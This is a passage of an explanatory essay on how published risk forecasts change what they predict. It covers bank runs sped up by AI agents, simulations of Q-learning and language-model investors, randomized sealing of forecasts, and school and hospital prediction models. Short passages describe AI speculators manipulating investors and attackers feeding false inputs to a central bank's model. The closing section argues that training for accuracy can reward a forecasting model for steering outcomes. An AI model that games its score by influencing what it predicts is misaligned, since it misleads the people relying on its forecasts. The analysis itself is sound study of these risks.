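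If the central bank published the ranking every quarter, depositors might get used to it, much as the stigma faded for the banks on the early RFC lists. But a bank's fall from 30th to 90th between two editions would still shock them, and a change in the model could cause such a fall even if the bank itself had not changed.

Banks would adjust to the ranking as well. If the model counted emergency borrowing as a bad sign, banks that could manage without it would stop borrowing, and those that couldn't would fall to the bottom of the ranking. The ranking would then identify weak banks more accurately, partly because it had discouraged other banks from taking help they could have used.

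Deposit insurance would limit the damage, but less than it did for New York's small-town savers in 1934. Anderson and Copeland report that about 40% of deposits in US banks were uninsured in mid-2019. The owners of that money would have a strong reason to check the ranking as soon as it came out. An authority would therefore need to arrange the support before publishing a ranking, and be able to announce both together.

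## What changes when AI systems act on the warnings

So far, most readers of official warnings have been people, who must notice the news, decide what to do and log in before they can move money. Software can do all of this in seconds. Trading systems already read news and place orders, companies use treasury software to manage cash at several banks, and some bank customers have started using personal AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own.

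Machine-learning systems account for 60–70% of share trading in the US and other major markets, according to the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Generative AI could read a financial stability report and reason about it, but Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that firms did not yet widely use it to trade unsupervised, EconoTimes reports. St. Clair (2026) found in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, though they have an interest in believing this.

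Nobody has yet documented a bank run that AI agents started or sped up. The evidence on how AI agents would respond to a warning comes from theory, simulations and runs by human depositors.

### Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, which Barr led, found that customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. In 2008 IndyMac lost about 7% of its deposits in 11 business days. At that pace, losing a quarter would have taken about 40 business days.

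As far as anyone knows, people made these decisions. Many of the depositors were technology companies whose founders and investors knew each other. Most of their money was uninsured, and they could spread the news by phone and withdraw online. By Friday morning they had asked for far more than the bank could pay, so faster decisions would have made little difference. AI agents would matter more on the first day of such a run, when the bank still has some time to look for a buyer or an emergency loan.

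Barr discussed this danger in Milan on 16 November 2026, in his speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), he described agents that watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits automatically. If many acted together, a run could develop in minutes. Major banks told the Federal Reserve that agents had already tried to act in retail accounts, and that the banks could not always verify the customer's permission. Barr gave no count of these attempts, which may not have led to completed transfers. He suggested that banks require explicit consent for each action and put technical limits on agents.

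Agents could also make a run possible by watching the news for depositors who otherwise wouldn't. The example bank from the discussion of runs can still pay everyone who waits in full after 44 of its 100 depositors have left. If only 40 depositors follow the news, the bank is safe from panic, because waiting is still the better choice even if all 40 leave. If agents watch the news for another 30, then 70 depositors might leave, and those who wait would get back only 0.37 each, even though the bank's loans are the same.

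A well-designed agent might also prevent some withdrawals by checking whether its customer's deposits are insured and, if they are, explaining that there is no need to move the money. This wouldn't help with uninsured deposits, and an agent instructed to avoid any risk or delay might move insured money anyway.

### Why fast withdrawals make a system more fragile

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, add speed to a global game much like the regime change game described earlier. Here staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis. AI investors always get out if they try, but a human's attempt succeeds only with probability p. If AI investors make up a share μ of the total, the system collapses when its strength is below

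θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With invented values of 0.5 for c / b and 0.6 for p, a market of humans collapses when its strength is below 0.30. The cutoff rises to 0.40 if half the investors are AI and to 0.50 if all are. AI investors make the market more fragile because more attempts to withdraw succeed, which gives everyone a stronger reason to withdraw early. In this calculation, the AI investors are no better informed and no more nervous than the humans.

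This is an argument for Barr's technical limits. If agents' attempts also failed 40% of the time, the cutoff would return to 0.30. But the model leaves out how people would react to the failed attempts, and news that a bank was blocking transfers could frighten depositors more than the original warning.

### When many agents use the same model

Barr also warned that traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. In February 2025 he had already said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI’s speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025).

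Two days after the Milan speech, the ECB published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). The study found that a shared technology can expose banks and asset managers to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The study calls for better data on who uses AI, stronger oversight of the main providers and changes to market safeguards.

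These officials are describing a possibility, and their other worries about AI are more conventional. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the market contacts in the Federal Reserve's latest survey named AI as a risk to the financial system. They mentioned cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices if AI companies' earnings disappoint.

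Having many agents use the same model can be dangerous even if it makes no more mistakes than separate models would. Imagine 1,000 depositors whose agents each have a 5% chance of misreading a warning and leaving a sound bank. If the agents make their mistakes independently, about 50 depositors leave after each warning, and the bank can easily cover their withdrawals. If every agent uses the same model and gets the same answer, usually nobody leaves, but one time in twenty all 1,000 do. Average withdrawals are 5% in both cases, so a study of average reactions would miss the difference.

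Accurate models can also make people act more alike. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, better private information doesn't change which systems collapse, but it makes investors' reactions more extreme. Suppose investors run when they estimate a system's strength to be below 0.5, and their errors are spread evenly up to 0.2 in either direction. About 38% then run on a system of strength 0.55, which survives, and about 63% run on one of strength 0.45, which collapses. If the errors are at most 0.05, nobody runs on the stronger system and everybody runs on the weaker one.

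Shared data and similar model designs are a further problem because they make investors' private estimates more like public information. Danielsson and Uthemann think that, as AI investors take up more of the market, it therefore becomes more likely that either calm or a run could result. An official warning would then reach agents that could already predict each other's reactions fairly well.

### The ECB simulations

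The most direct evidence on AI investors comes from *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments the ECB summarized in a May 2026 research bulletin. In the experiments, AI agents managed shares in a simulated mutual fund. Each agent decided independently whether to stay invested or redeem its shares, meaning sell them back to the fund for cash.

The result depended on the state of the economy and on what the other agents did. A weak enough economy made the fund insolvent even if nobody redeemed, while in a strong enough one nobody had a good reason to redeem, because the fund could survive even if everybody did. Between these levels there were two equilibria, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank, which is why the researchers consider the game relevant to bank runs.

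The experiments used two kinds of agent. Some learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Such an agent estimates what each action is worth, usually takes the one with the higher estimate, and adjusts that estimate after seeing the result. The others were large language models, which received a description of the situation and reasoned about what to do.

The Q-learning agents all redeemed, even when the economy was strong and the fund was in no danger. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Redeeming paid a small, certain amount, while staying invested paid nothing when the fund defaulted. Each default lowered the value the agents assigned to staying.

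A single default can lead an agent to keep redeeming even when staying pays more on average. In a simple example, redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five and nothing in the other, an average of 1.6. An agent that correctly values staying at 1.6 then experiences a default and moves its estimate halfway toward the new result, to 0.8. Redeeming now has the higher estimate, so the agent redeems. Unless it happens to try staying again, it won't see the good results that would correct its estimate. If most other agents have also learned to redeem and the fund is only moderately strong, their redemptions will cause it to fail, and staying really will pay nothing.

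The language model agents never redeemed when the economy was strong. When its strength was intermediate, some redeemed and others stayed, although the agents were identical and had the same instructions. To find out why, the researchers used another language model to sort the agents' written reasoning by what each expected the others to do. The agents formed different expectations because the instructions gave them no reason to prefer one equilibrium to the other. As the economy improved, more of them expected the others to stay, and redemptions fell.

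Anand and colleagues then gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the state of the economy. The language models formed more similar expectations and took the same action, much as the theory of global games predicts. The Q-learning agents behaved as before because they had learned from payoffs and not from the accuracy of information.

A useful next experiment would add an official warning, which could steer the language models toward one of the two equilibria and so turn scattered redemptions into a run. Researchers could give every agent the same warning but tell only half of the groups that everyone else had received it. The difference between the two sets of groups would measure the effect of publicity, which is hard to measure by surveying savers. Agents that had learned only from payoffs would probably not respond to the warning unless their designers had included warnings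 in their training.

### Does AI absorb small shocks and speed up large ones?

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI can steady the financial system or destabilize it, depending on the size of the shock and how well the authorities have prepared. They assume that a financial firm maximizes its profits as long as its survival isn't in doubt. After a small shock, an AI system can quickly work out that there is no reason to run, which prevents some needless selling. After a large shock, when the firm's priority is survival, it can work out just as quickly that the firm should get out before others do. A crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours.

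The language models in the simulations fit the first half of this argument, since they stayed calm when the fund was strong. They fit the second half only after receiving private estimates. Without those estimates, their responses to trouble varied, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann's model predicts that investors with very precise information will nearly all do the same thing.

The Q-learning agents contradict the first half of Danielsson and Uthemann's argument. They staged a run on a strong fund, so they would have turned a small shock, or no shock at all, into a crisis. They were not the rational investors the argument assumes, because they had learned the wrong value for staying invested and had stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected it. The argument seems sound for agents that can reason about their situation, but much less convincing for agents that learn mainly from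 bad outcomes.

The simulations provide less evidence about how quickly agents would redeem. They measured how many agents redeemed at each level of the economy, but a real run is also dangerous because the money leaves before anyone can respond.

There are good reasons not to expect the Q-learning result in real markets. A trading firm would soon notice that its program sold everything in good times, and would fix or replace it. Real defaults are also too rare to provide much training data, so the firm would have to train the program in a simulator. How readily the program sold to avoid a default would then depend on how often the simulator's designers included one. A firm that filled its training data with crises to make its system safer could end up with one that sold too readily.

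The language model results may be closer to how personal agents would behave, since thousands of customers could well use the same model. But customers have different balances and give different instructions, and some would want to approve a transfer first. The experiments also date from 2025, so their models are older than those people use now. The distinction between language models and agents trained by trial and error may not last, because developers also train language models that way. A language model trained on trading profits might reason well about a warning and still have learned to sell too soon.

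Klement (2026), in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, defends the use of simulations because AI-driven investment is not yet a large enough part of the market to study directly. That is a fair defense, but it means researchers should treat the results as a list of behaviors to test for in real agents, not as a forecast of how often runs will happen.

### Agents that learn to predict the warning

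An agent could estimate the authority's model from past warnings and public data, as a fund with a newspaper archive could do for SPOT. It could then predict an official warning and trade before the authority issues it.

Suppose a bank's shares are at 100. AI trading agents expect a 30% chance that the central bank will issue a warning next week, which would cut the price to 90, and a 70% chance that it won't, which would lift the price to 101. The expected price is 97.7, so agents that trade on this forecast will push the price down to about 97.7 before the central bank says anything. If the warning then comes, the price will fall by 7.9% on the day instead of 10%, which makes the warning's effect look smaller than it was.

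The early fall can also change the authority's forecast. If its model uses share prices, as many risk models do, the drop to 97.7 will raise its estimate of the bank's risk. An estimate that was just below the warning threshold could now exceed it. The agents would then have helped cause the warning they expected.

This would also weaken announcements meant to prevent panic. An agent that predicted Basak and Zhou's alert an hour early could do as much damage as a leaked draft.

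Some agents might go further and exploit other investors' reactions. Research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein finds that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). A warning could give such speculators an opportunity, because they would know roughly when these investors were about to sell. The authority could make its warnings harder to predict by changing its model often or adding randomness, but that would also make them harder for honest readers to interpret.

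### When the authority and the market use related models

The November 2026 edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* notes that public authorities, like private firms, rely heavily on a few technology providers. A central bank and the traders who read its warnings could therefore be using versions of the same language model to read the same news. If the model wrongly flags a bank as being in trouble, it may do so for both the central bank and the traders.

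The traders would then see an official warning that agreed with their own systems, and might take it as confirmation. How much the warning should worry them depends on how closely the models are related. The table uses the invented crisis model from earlier, in which a single alarm means a 14% chance of a crisis.

| Relation between the authority's model and the trader's | Chance of a crisis if both raise the alarm |
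|---|---|
| Independent errors | 57% |
| One repeats the other's answer 80% of the time and is otherwise independent | 16% |
| Identical | 14% |

A trader who wrongly assumed that the models were independent would put the chance of a crisis at 57% when it was really about 16%. The central bank could make the same mistake if it took falling share prices as the market's independent view. The prices would then reflect the central bank's own view back to it, as Morris, Shin and Tong feared, but shared models make this possible even before the central bank speaks.

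The error can then grow. The traders' systems sell the bank's shares, the fall in price raises the central bank's estimate, and the higher estimate leads to a warning that causes more selling. Everyone involved could truthfully say that the latest evidence supported their model. If each round of selling is 60% as large as the one before, an initial fall of 4% eventually reaches 10% in total. If each round is as large as the last, the selling continues until someone intervenes or no sellers remain.

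Related models can also miss the same danger. If neither the central bank's model nor the traders' systems detect it, share prices stay high and no warning appears, and the central bank and the traders may each be reassured by the other's calm. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a similar problem they call wrong-way risk. People come to trust AI because it handles many ordinary decisions well, so they may rely on it most in a crisis, where it has had the least practice.

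The central bank's warning is much better evidence if its estimate depends mainly on confidential supervisory information than if it is based on prices and news. But a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which information the bank used, and an AI agent may give both kinds of warning the same weight.

Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms. This could help a supervisor find out in advance how the firms' agents would respond to a warning. It could also make the problem worse if the authority's estimates flowed back to the firms, since their models would then have even more information in common.

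### Forged warnings and manipulated inputs

AI agents that act on warnings within seconds could also act on a fake warning. Someone who had bet against a bank's shares might publish a convincing fake central bank warning about the bank, and agents could sell the shares or move deposits before the central bank could deny it. Danielsson and Uthemann's model suggests that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation can start a crisis if the system is already near its tipping point. A denial may come too late, because the withdrawals themselves could give the remaining depositors a good reason to withdraw their money too.

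Central banks can reduce this risk by adding a digital signature to every warning, so that software can check where it came from. The signature would not help if an attacker had manipulated the model's inputs instead. A trader could push up the price of a thinly traded option that the central bank's model relies on, or plant alarming stories in the news sources that a model processes. The central bank would then sign and publish a false warning, which would pass an agent's signature check.

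## How to score a warning that may have changed the outcome

A digital signature can prove that a central bank issued a warning, but not that the warning was good. If no crisis follows, the model may have been wrong, or people may have prevented the crisis by acting on the warning. If a crisis follows, the model may have been right, or the warning may have caused the crisis. A decision not to warn is just as hard to judge, because a warning might have saved a bank that failed without one.

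Every case has two possible outcomes, one if the authority publishes a warning and one if it doesn't, and an evaluator sees only one of them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't help. Suppose a central bank publishes every forecast, and 12% of the lenders to which it gave a 30% chance of failure do fail. The model may overestimate the risk, or the warnings may have prevented some failures. More published forecasts would make the estimated failure rate more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

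### Sealing half the forecasts

The central bank could test whether publishing its forecasts changes outcomes by withholding some of them at random. Suppose its model gives many similar lenders a 30% chance of failure, and the staff toss a coin for each one. They publish the forecast if the coin lands heads and seal it if it lands tails. To seal a forecast, they record it with a timestamp and show it to nobody who could act on it. The results below are invented.

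| | Sealed | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 30% | 30% |
| Lenders that failed | 30% | 12% |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.138 |

A coin flip determined which forecasts were published, so the two groups of lenders should be alike in every other way. The lenders whose forecasts were sealed therefore show what would have happened to the others without publication. The model was well calibrated, and publication cut the risk of failure by 18 percentage points.

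Yet the published forecasts, which are badly calibrated, have the better Brier score. When every lender in a group gets the same forecast p, and a share q of them fail, the score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part of each score penalizes miscalibration, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. The sealed forecasts score 0 + 0.210, and the published ones score 0.032 + 0.106. Failures were easier to predict when they were rarer, as in the earlier example of a hundred lenders.

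A harmful warning can improve the score too. If the model gives each lender a 60% chance of failing, and 60% of the lenders with sealed forecasts fail but 90% of those with published forecasts do, the score improves from 0.24 to 0.18. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could not tell this case from the earlier success.

Choosing at random which forecasts to publish matters as much as sealing them. Suppose officials instead publish only the forecasts that worry them most. Without a warning, 40% of the lenders in those forecasts would fail, and publication cuts this to 22%. If 15% of the other lenders fail, a simple comparison of the two groups would make publication appear to raise the risk of failure by seven percentage points, when it actually lowered it by 18.

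### What can go wrong with a trial

The authority can prove that it didn't later alter a sealed forecast by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited it. Keeping the forecast from supervisors is harder, and arguably wrong if a bank is in danger. If supervisors see every forecast, the trial measures only what publication adds to their work. That effect may be more useful to know, but the sealed half of the forecasts then tests the model less well, because supervisors will have prevented some of the failures.

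Unsealing the ratings can also cause trouble. Depositors who learn that their bank had a secret 30% rating last year may wonder what its rating is now. The authority could avoid this by publishing only the totals for each group.

Hospitals face a similar problem when they judge models that predict which patients will die. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a paper on medical ethics, suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that a prediction influenced, and looking for cases where doctors decided without seeing a prediction or treated the patient despite it. This requires no experiment, but it gives weaker evidence than random assignment, because a doctor who ignores a bleak forecast may have noticed something that the model missed.

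A trial that randomly releases forecasts about banks can overstate the damage the warnings do. If depositors move money from the named banks to those with sealed forecasts, the first group gets weaker and the second stronger. Randomizing whole regions would reduce this problem, but it would leave far fewer units to compare.

The trial also changes what depositors can infer when their lender isn't named. Suppose 20 of 100 lenders have a high risk rating, and the authority publishes ten of those ratings at random. Ten of the 90 unnamed lenders also have a high rating, so a depositor at an unnamed lender faces an 11% chance that it is one of them. If the authority published every high rating, the chance would be zero. The trial therefore compares named lenders with unnamed lenders whose depositors have more reason to worry than they normally would.

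Having too few cases may be the biggest obstacle. By the usual formulas, about 80 lenders in each half would be enough to detect a drop from 30% to 12%. Detecting a drop from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 in each half, far more lenders than most countries have.

Officials would also find it hard to justify withholding a warning they already believe will help. Staggered release is easier to defend, because everyone gets the warning eventually. An authority could introduce a regional risk report in one region a month, in random order, and compare the regions that have it with those still waiting. This works only for effects that appear before the last region gets its report, and the comparison is weaker if people in the waiting regions read about the first reports in the news.

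A subtler method is to publish slightly different figures for similar lenders. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) identifies three situations in which an analyst can separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the lender's own characteristics: the forecasts include some randomness, the model is more flexible than the real relationship between characteristics and outcomes, or the model gives only a few distinct outputs, such as "high" and "low". To add randomness, the authority could take lenders whose estimate is 30% and publish 28% for some and 32% for others. All three situations require a record of the forecasts. If the random changes were only a few points, the authority would also need thousands of cases to see any effect, and it would have to tell readers that it was altering the figures.

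### Comparisons without a coin toss

Many warning systems attach a label to everyone past a set score. People just on either side of the cut-off are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the label. The 1932 leak of emergency borrowers' names allowed a similar comparison, with a date as the cut-off. But the method measures the label's effect only near the cut-off, and a lender that barely qualifies as "high risk" may react differently from one that is nearly bankrupt.

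Event studies need no cut-off, but they measure only how far prices moved just after a warning. The authority mainly wants to know whether the lender would have failed without the warning.

If there is only one warning to study, researchers can build a synthetic control. They find a weighted mix of other lenders whose deposits moved like the named lender's before the warning, then use the mix to estimate what would have happened to the named lender's deposits without the warning. The estimate is wrong if the warning also frightened depositors at the other lenders, which is likely when those lenders resemble the named one.

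### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

One of the best-measured public warning systems is a model that Wisconsin used from 2012 to 2023 to estimate each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the model's forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders and estimated whether the warnings had helped.

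The state trained new models every year on more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and the size of the school. School staff could log on to see each student's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The warnings went to staff, not the public, so they are more like a central bank's private message to supervisors than a published alarm.

The model ranked students fairly well. About 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC, a measure of ranking, was 0.80, meaning there is an 80% chance that the model gave a randomly chosen graduate a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate.

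The scores were much less accurate as probabilities, because students graduated far more often than the model predicted. Successful warnings may explain some of this difference, but probably not much. White students with scores of around 35% graduated about 80% of the time, a gap of 45 points, while the estimated effect of a high-risk label was only about five points.

Students got a high-risk label if their score was below about 75.5%. Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 students whose scores were within a percentage point of that cut-off. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. An effect of 4.8 points would be about as large as the effect of moving from a below-average school to one of the better ones, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

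The comparison could also understate or overstate the system's benefit. If the system made counselors more attentive to everyone, students on both sides of the line would have gained, and the comparison would miss that gain. If counselors took time away from moderate-risk students to help those labeled high-risk, the gap between the two groups would overstate the total benefit. Schools could have helped show whether either happened by recording what they did, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically collected data on the help students received.

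Earlier randomized trials of similar systems were not very encouraging. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show much about the effect on graduation.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have done as well without individual scores, by directing help to students according to their schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts. The argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate, which may be too optimistic. Still, a system can be accurate, and even effective, without being better than a simpler one. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level warnings would also be "much more actionable".

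### Separate forecasts for publication and silence

A forecaster can reduce the confusion by stating two figures in advance, one for what will happen if the authority publishes the warning and one for what will happen if it doesn't. For the lenders in the coin-toss example, the right figures would have been 12% and 30%, and each half of the trial would have tested one of them.

An authority that publishes every warning and runs no trial never tests its forecasts of what would happen without a warning. Its staff could claim that 60% of lenders would have failed without the warnings, and no outcome would contradict them.

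Simulations can test both figures because a researcher can run the same world twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a set of forecasting tests for AI models, includes pilot runs that copy a simulated world and change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a government's treasury. It then checks whether telling a model about the change brings its forecast closer to the outcome in the altered world. Nobody has tested official warnings this way, and the result would depend on how realistically the simulated depositors behaved. But such a test could identify models that are bad at predicting the effects of a change before a central bank relies on them.

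### Pandemic forecasts

Epidemiologists often make forecasts that depend on what people do. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus. A week later the government ordered people to stay at home, and far fewer died in the months that followed. The lower death toll doesn't refute the projection, which applied only if no one acted.

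It also doesn't prove that the projection saved lives. The philosopher van Basshuysen notes in *Austinian model evaluation* (2023) that dire projections can lead people to keep their distance, which prevents the worst case. But in 2020 people were also reacting to news from abroad and to government orders, and van Basshuysen adds in *Performative Power in Science* that many began to keep their distance before the orders took effect. No comparable country had missed the news, so there was no comparison group like a sealed half.

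The size of a forecast's error doesn't show how much people changed their behavior, because epidemics grow by multiplication. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infections has about 9,500 new cases. If a warning persuades people to cut their contacts by a fifth, each infected person infects only two others, and the tenth round has about 1,000. A forecaster who was exactly right about the virus would overestimate that round's new cases by a factor of nine because of a modest change in behavior.

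A forecast can also be correct without having affected the outcome. In an example from van Basshuysen, a government follows its modelers' advice and pays people to get vaccinated. Uptake reaches the level the model predicted, but people would have gotten vaccinated without the payment, to protect their families.

Pandemics illustrate the problem of scoring warnings well, but they are a poor guide to what a bank warning will do. People who protect themselves by staying at home also protect everyone they would have met, whereas depositors who withdraw their money make a loss more likely for those who leave theirs in.

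### Accurate models whose use does harm

Doctors can also make a forecast come true through the treatment they choose. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital treats only those a model predicts are likely to live at least six months. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

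The table adds invented survival rates, for equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumor.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumors | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumors | 50% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model's AUC improves because using the model has widened the gap between the groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

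A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model would still forecast 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Either the doctors treat everyone as before, or they have changed only treatments that have no effect. A model that improves survival must therefore lose its calibration, as the published bank forecasts did in the coin-toss example.

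The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. With banks, opposite effects could cancel out. If publishing a 30% forecast cut the risk to 10% at half the lenders and raised it to 50% at the other half, the forecast would still look perfectly calibrated. An authority should therefore check calibration separately for different kinds of lender, such as those with mostly insured deposits and those with mostly uninsured deposits.

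A model's AUC can fall because people acted effectively on its warnings. In the same simple setting, suppose doctors who used to treat nobody begin treating the patients at highest risk. If the treatment works, those patients become more like the others, and the model gets worse at telling them apart. Supervisors who stepped in only at the weakest banks could see the same decline and wrongly scrap a useful model.

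These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient data. They suggest that the problem can occur without unusually strong treatments, but they don't show how common it is. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the model and then compare patients' outcomes. They also criticize American and European regulators, whose guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on accuracy.

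The philosophers King and Mertens write that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals", so neither people nor machines learn from them. A central bank that closed every lender with a forecast failure risk above 90% would never discover how many could have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds a case in which a prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. IndyMac may be an example. It would probably still have failed without the senator's letter, but more slowly, and an outcome score would be the same either way.

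### Judging a model by what its use achieves

If accuracy is a poor guide, an authority could judge its model by whether it has the intended effect. Van Basshuysen proposes roughly this for models that people use to change the world, borrowing from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that a promise can succeed or fail but is neither true nor false. If a central bank publishes warnings to get weak lenders to raise capital, it should ask whether the warnings led them to do so. If a forecast of a bank's failure started a run that made the bank fail, the forecast would be true, but the failure would be a harmful side effect and not a success.

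Van Basshuysen suggests measuring a forecast's influence by estimating how far it moves the outcome from what would have happened without publication, across all the figures that the authority might publish. For the two lenders from the discussion of fixed points, if silence has the same effect as publishing zero, the average shift is 30 points for the lender with nervous depositors and 25 for the one whose owners add capital. By this measure, the forecasts are about equally powerful, although publication endangers one lender and protects the other. The average also includes extreme figures that no central bank would publish.

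Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard object that influencing the outcome is "never a legitimate purpose for a model". Officials and the public need an unbiased estimate of costs and benefits to decide what to do, and modelers who aim at a particular outcome have already decided for them. *Performative Paternalism* describes the worry as scientists imposing their own values under the cover of "following the science".

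In reply, van Basshuysen argues that an honest forecast leaves the decision with officials, because it hasn't yet changed anything when they weigh their options. Deception would be wrong, such as exaggerating the danger of a disease to get more people vaccinated. This seems right, but the temptation to deceive remains. Suppose the central bank published 60% instead of 30% for the lenders in the coin-toss example, and this cut failures to 8% instead of 12%. If the bank judged its staff only by results, they would have a good reason to exaggerate.

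Sealing some forecasts would expose exaggerated ones. Staff would have to record each figure before a coin toss determined whether it was published unchanged or kept sealed. If they gave a group of lenders a 60% chance of failure, half of those forecasts would stay sealed, and the exaggeration would show when only 30% of the lenders in that half failed. The authority could then reward good results without rewarding exaggeration, as long as it also penalized errors in the sealed half.

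In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen accepts that an exaggerated warning can prevent a threat when people would have reacted too slowly to an accurate one, but he argues that a forecast's influence should match its quality. His example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of GDP to negative growth. Politicians used it to justify spending cuts before critics found a spreadsheet error and other flaws.

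Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) argue in *Making a Murderer* that predicting whether defendants will reoffend can push them toward crime. They therefore propose a stricter rule for software that makes these predictions. It should predict only from causes that don't depend on the prediction, and developers should answer for any harm if it uses other causes.

For a bank, that would mean forecasting losses on its loans and leaving out the fear that the forecast might cause. The forecast would be easier to score, because investigators can sometimes follow the loans after a run. But fear does cause bank failures, and a forecast that excluded it could make a bank with many uninsured deposits look safer than it is. Publishing the forecast could still start a run. The proposal would clarify what a forecast means, but the authority would still have to measure the effect of publishing it.

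### A scorecard with three results

An authority can avoid much of this confusion by reporting forecast quality, the effect of publication and the effect on welfare separately.

| | What to measure | Lenders in the coin-toss example | Wisconsin schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast quality | Accuracy of sealed forecasts, compared with a simple benchmark | Calibrated at 30% | Ranked students well but gave most too low a chance of graduating |
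| Publication effect | Change in the chance of the event | 18 points fewer failures | About 5 points more graduation from a high-risk label, possibly none |
| Welfare | Benefits minus costs, compared with the best alternative | Depends on the costs | Targeting by school might do as well |

The benchmark matters because a model can be calibrated without distinguishing weak lenders from strong ones. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) recommends comparing forecasts with existing alternatives, including historical averages. It also gives an illustrative example of a flood model that predicted "10 of the last 3 large-scale floods" and whose developers never reported its false alarms. Wisconsin's first result is less certain than it looks, because schools had already acted on the scores that Perdomo and colleagues tested.

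Measuring a warning's effect on welfare requires putting a dollar value on its benefits and harms. Suppose each failure costs the public $50 million, and each published warning costs the lender and its customers $4 million, whether or not the lender was ever in danger. If 100 published warnings prevent 18 failures, they save $900 million and cost $400 million, for a net gain of $500 million. Now suppose private letters to the same lenders would prevent only 12 failures but cost $500,000 each. The net gain would be $550 million, so the letters would be the better policy even though they prevent fewer failures.

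A total can also hide who is harmed. Seventy of the 100 lenders would have survived without any warning, yet together they bear $280 million of the cost. In Wisconsin, non-White students had to be at greater risk than White students to get the same score, so a school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put some non-White students behind White students who were at lower risk. A high-risk label could also harm the students who received it. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), one former student said the state was not giving such children a chance, because "you're already labeling them".

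## Why training for accuracy can favour self-fulfilling warnings

Developers use scores like the Brier score to train forecasting models as well as to grade them. If a model's forecasts can change the outcome, training it for a better score may also train it to make the outcome easier to predict.

### How a score that rewards honesty can reward influence

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome. Statisticians call the rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is proper as long as the event has the same chance, q, whatever the forecaster reports. As in the coin-toss example, a report of p then has an expected score of

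(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over the second part, so the best report is p = q, which makes the first part zero.

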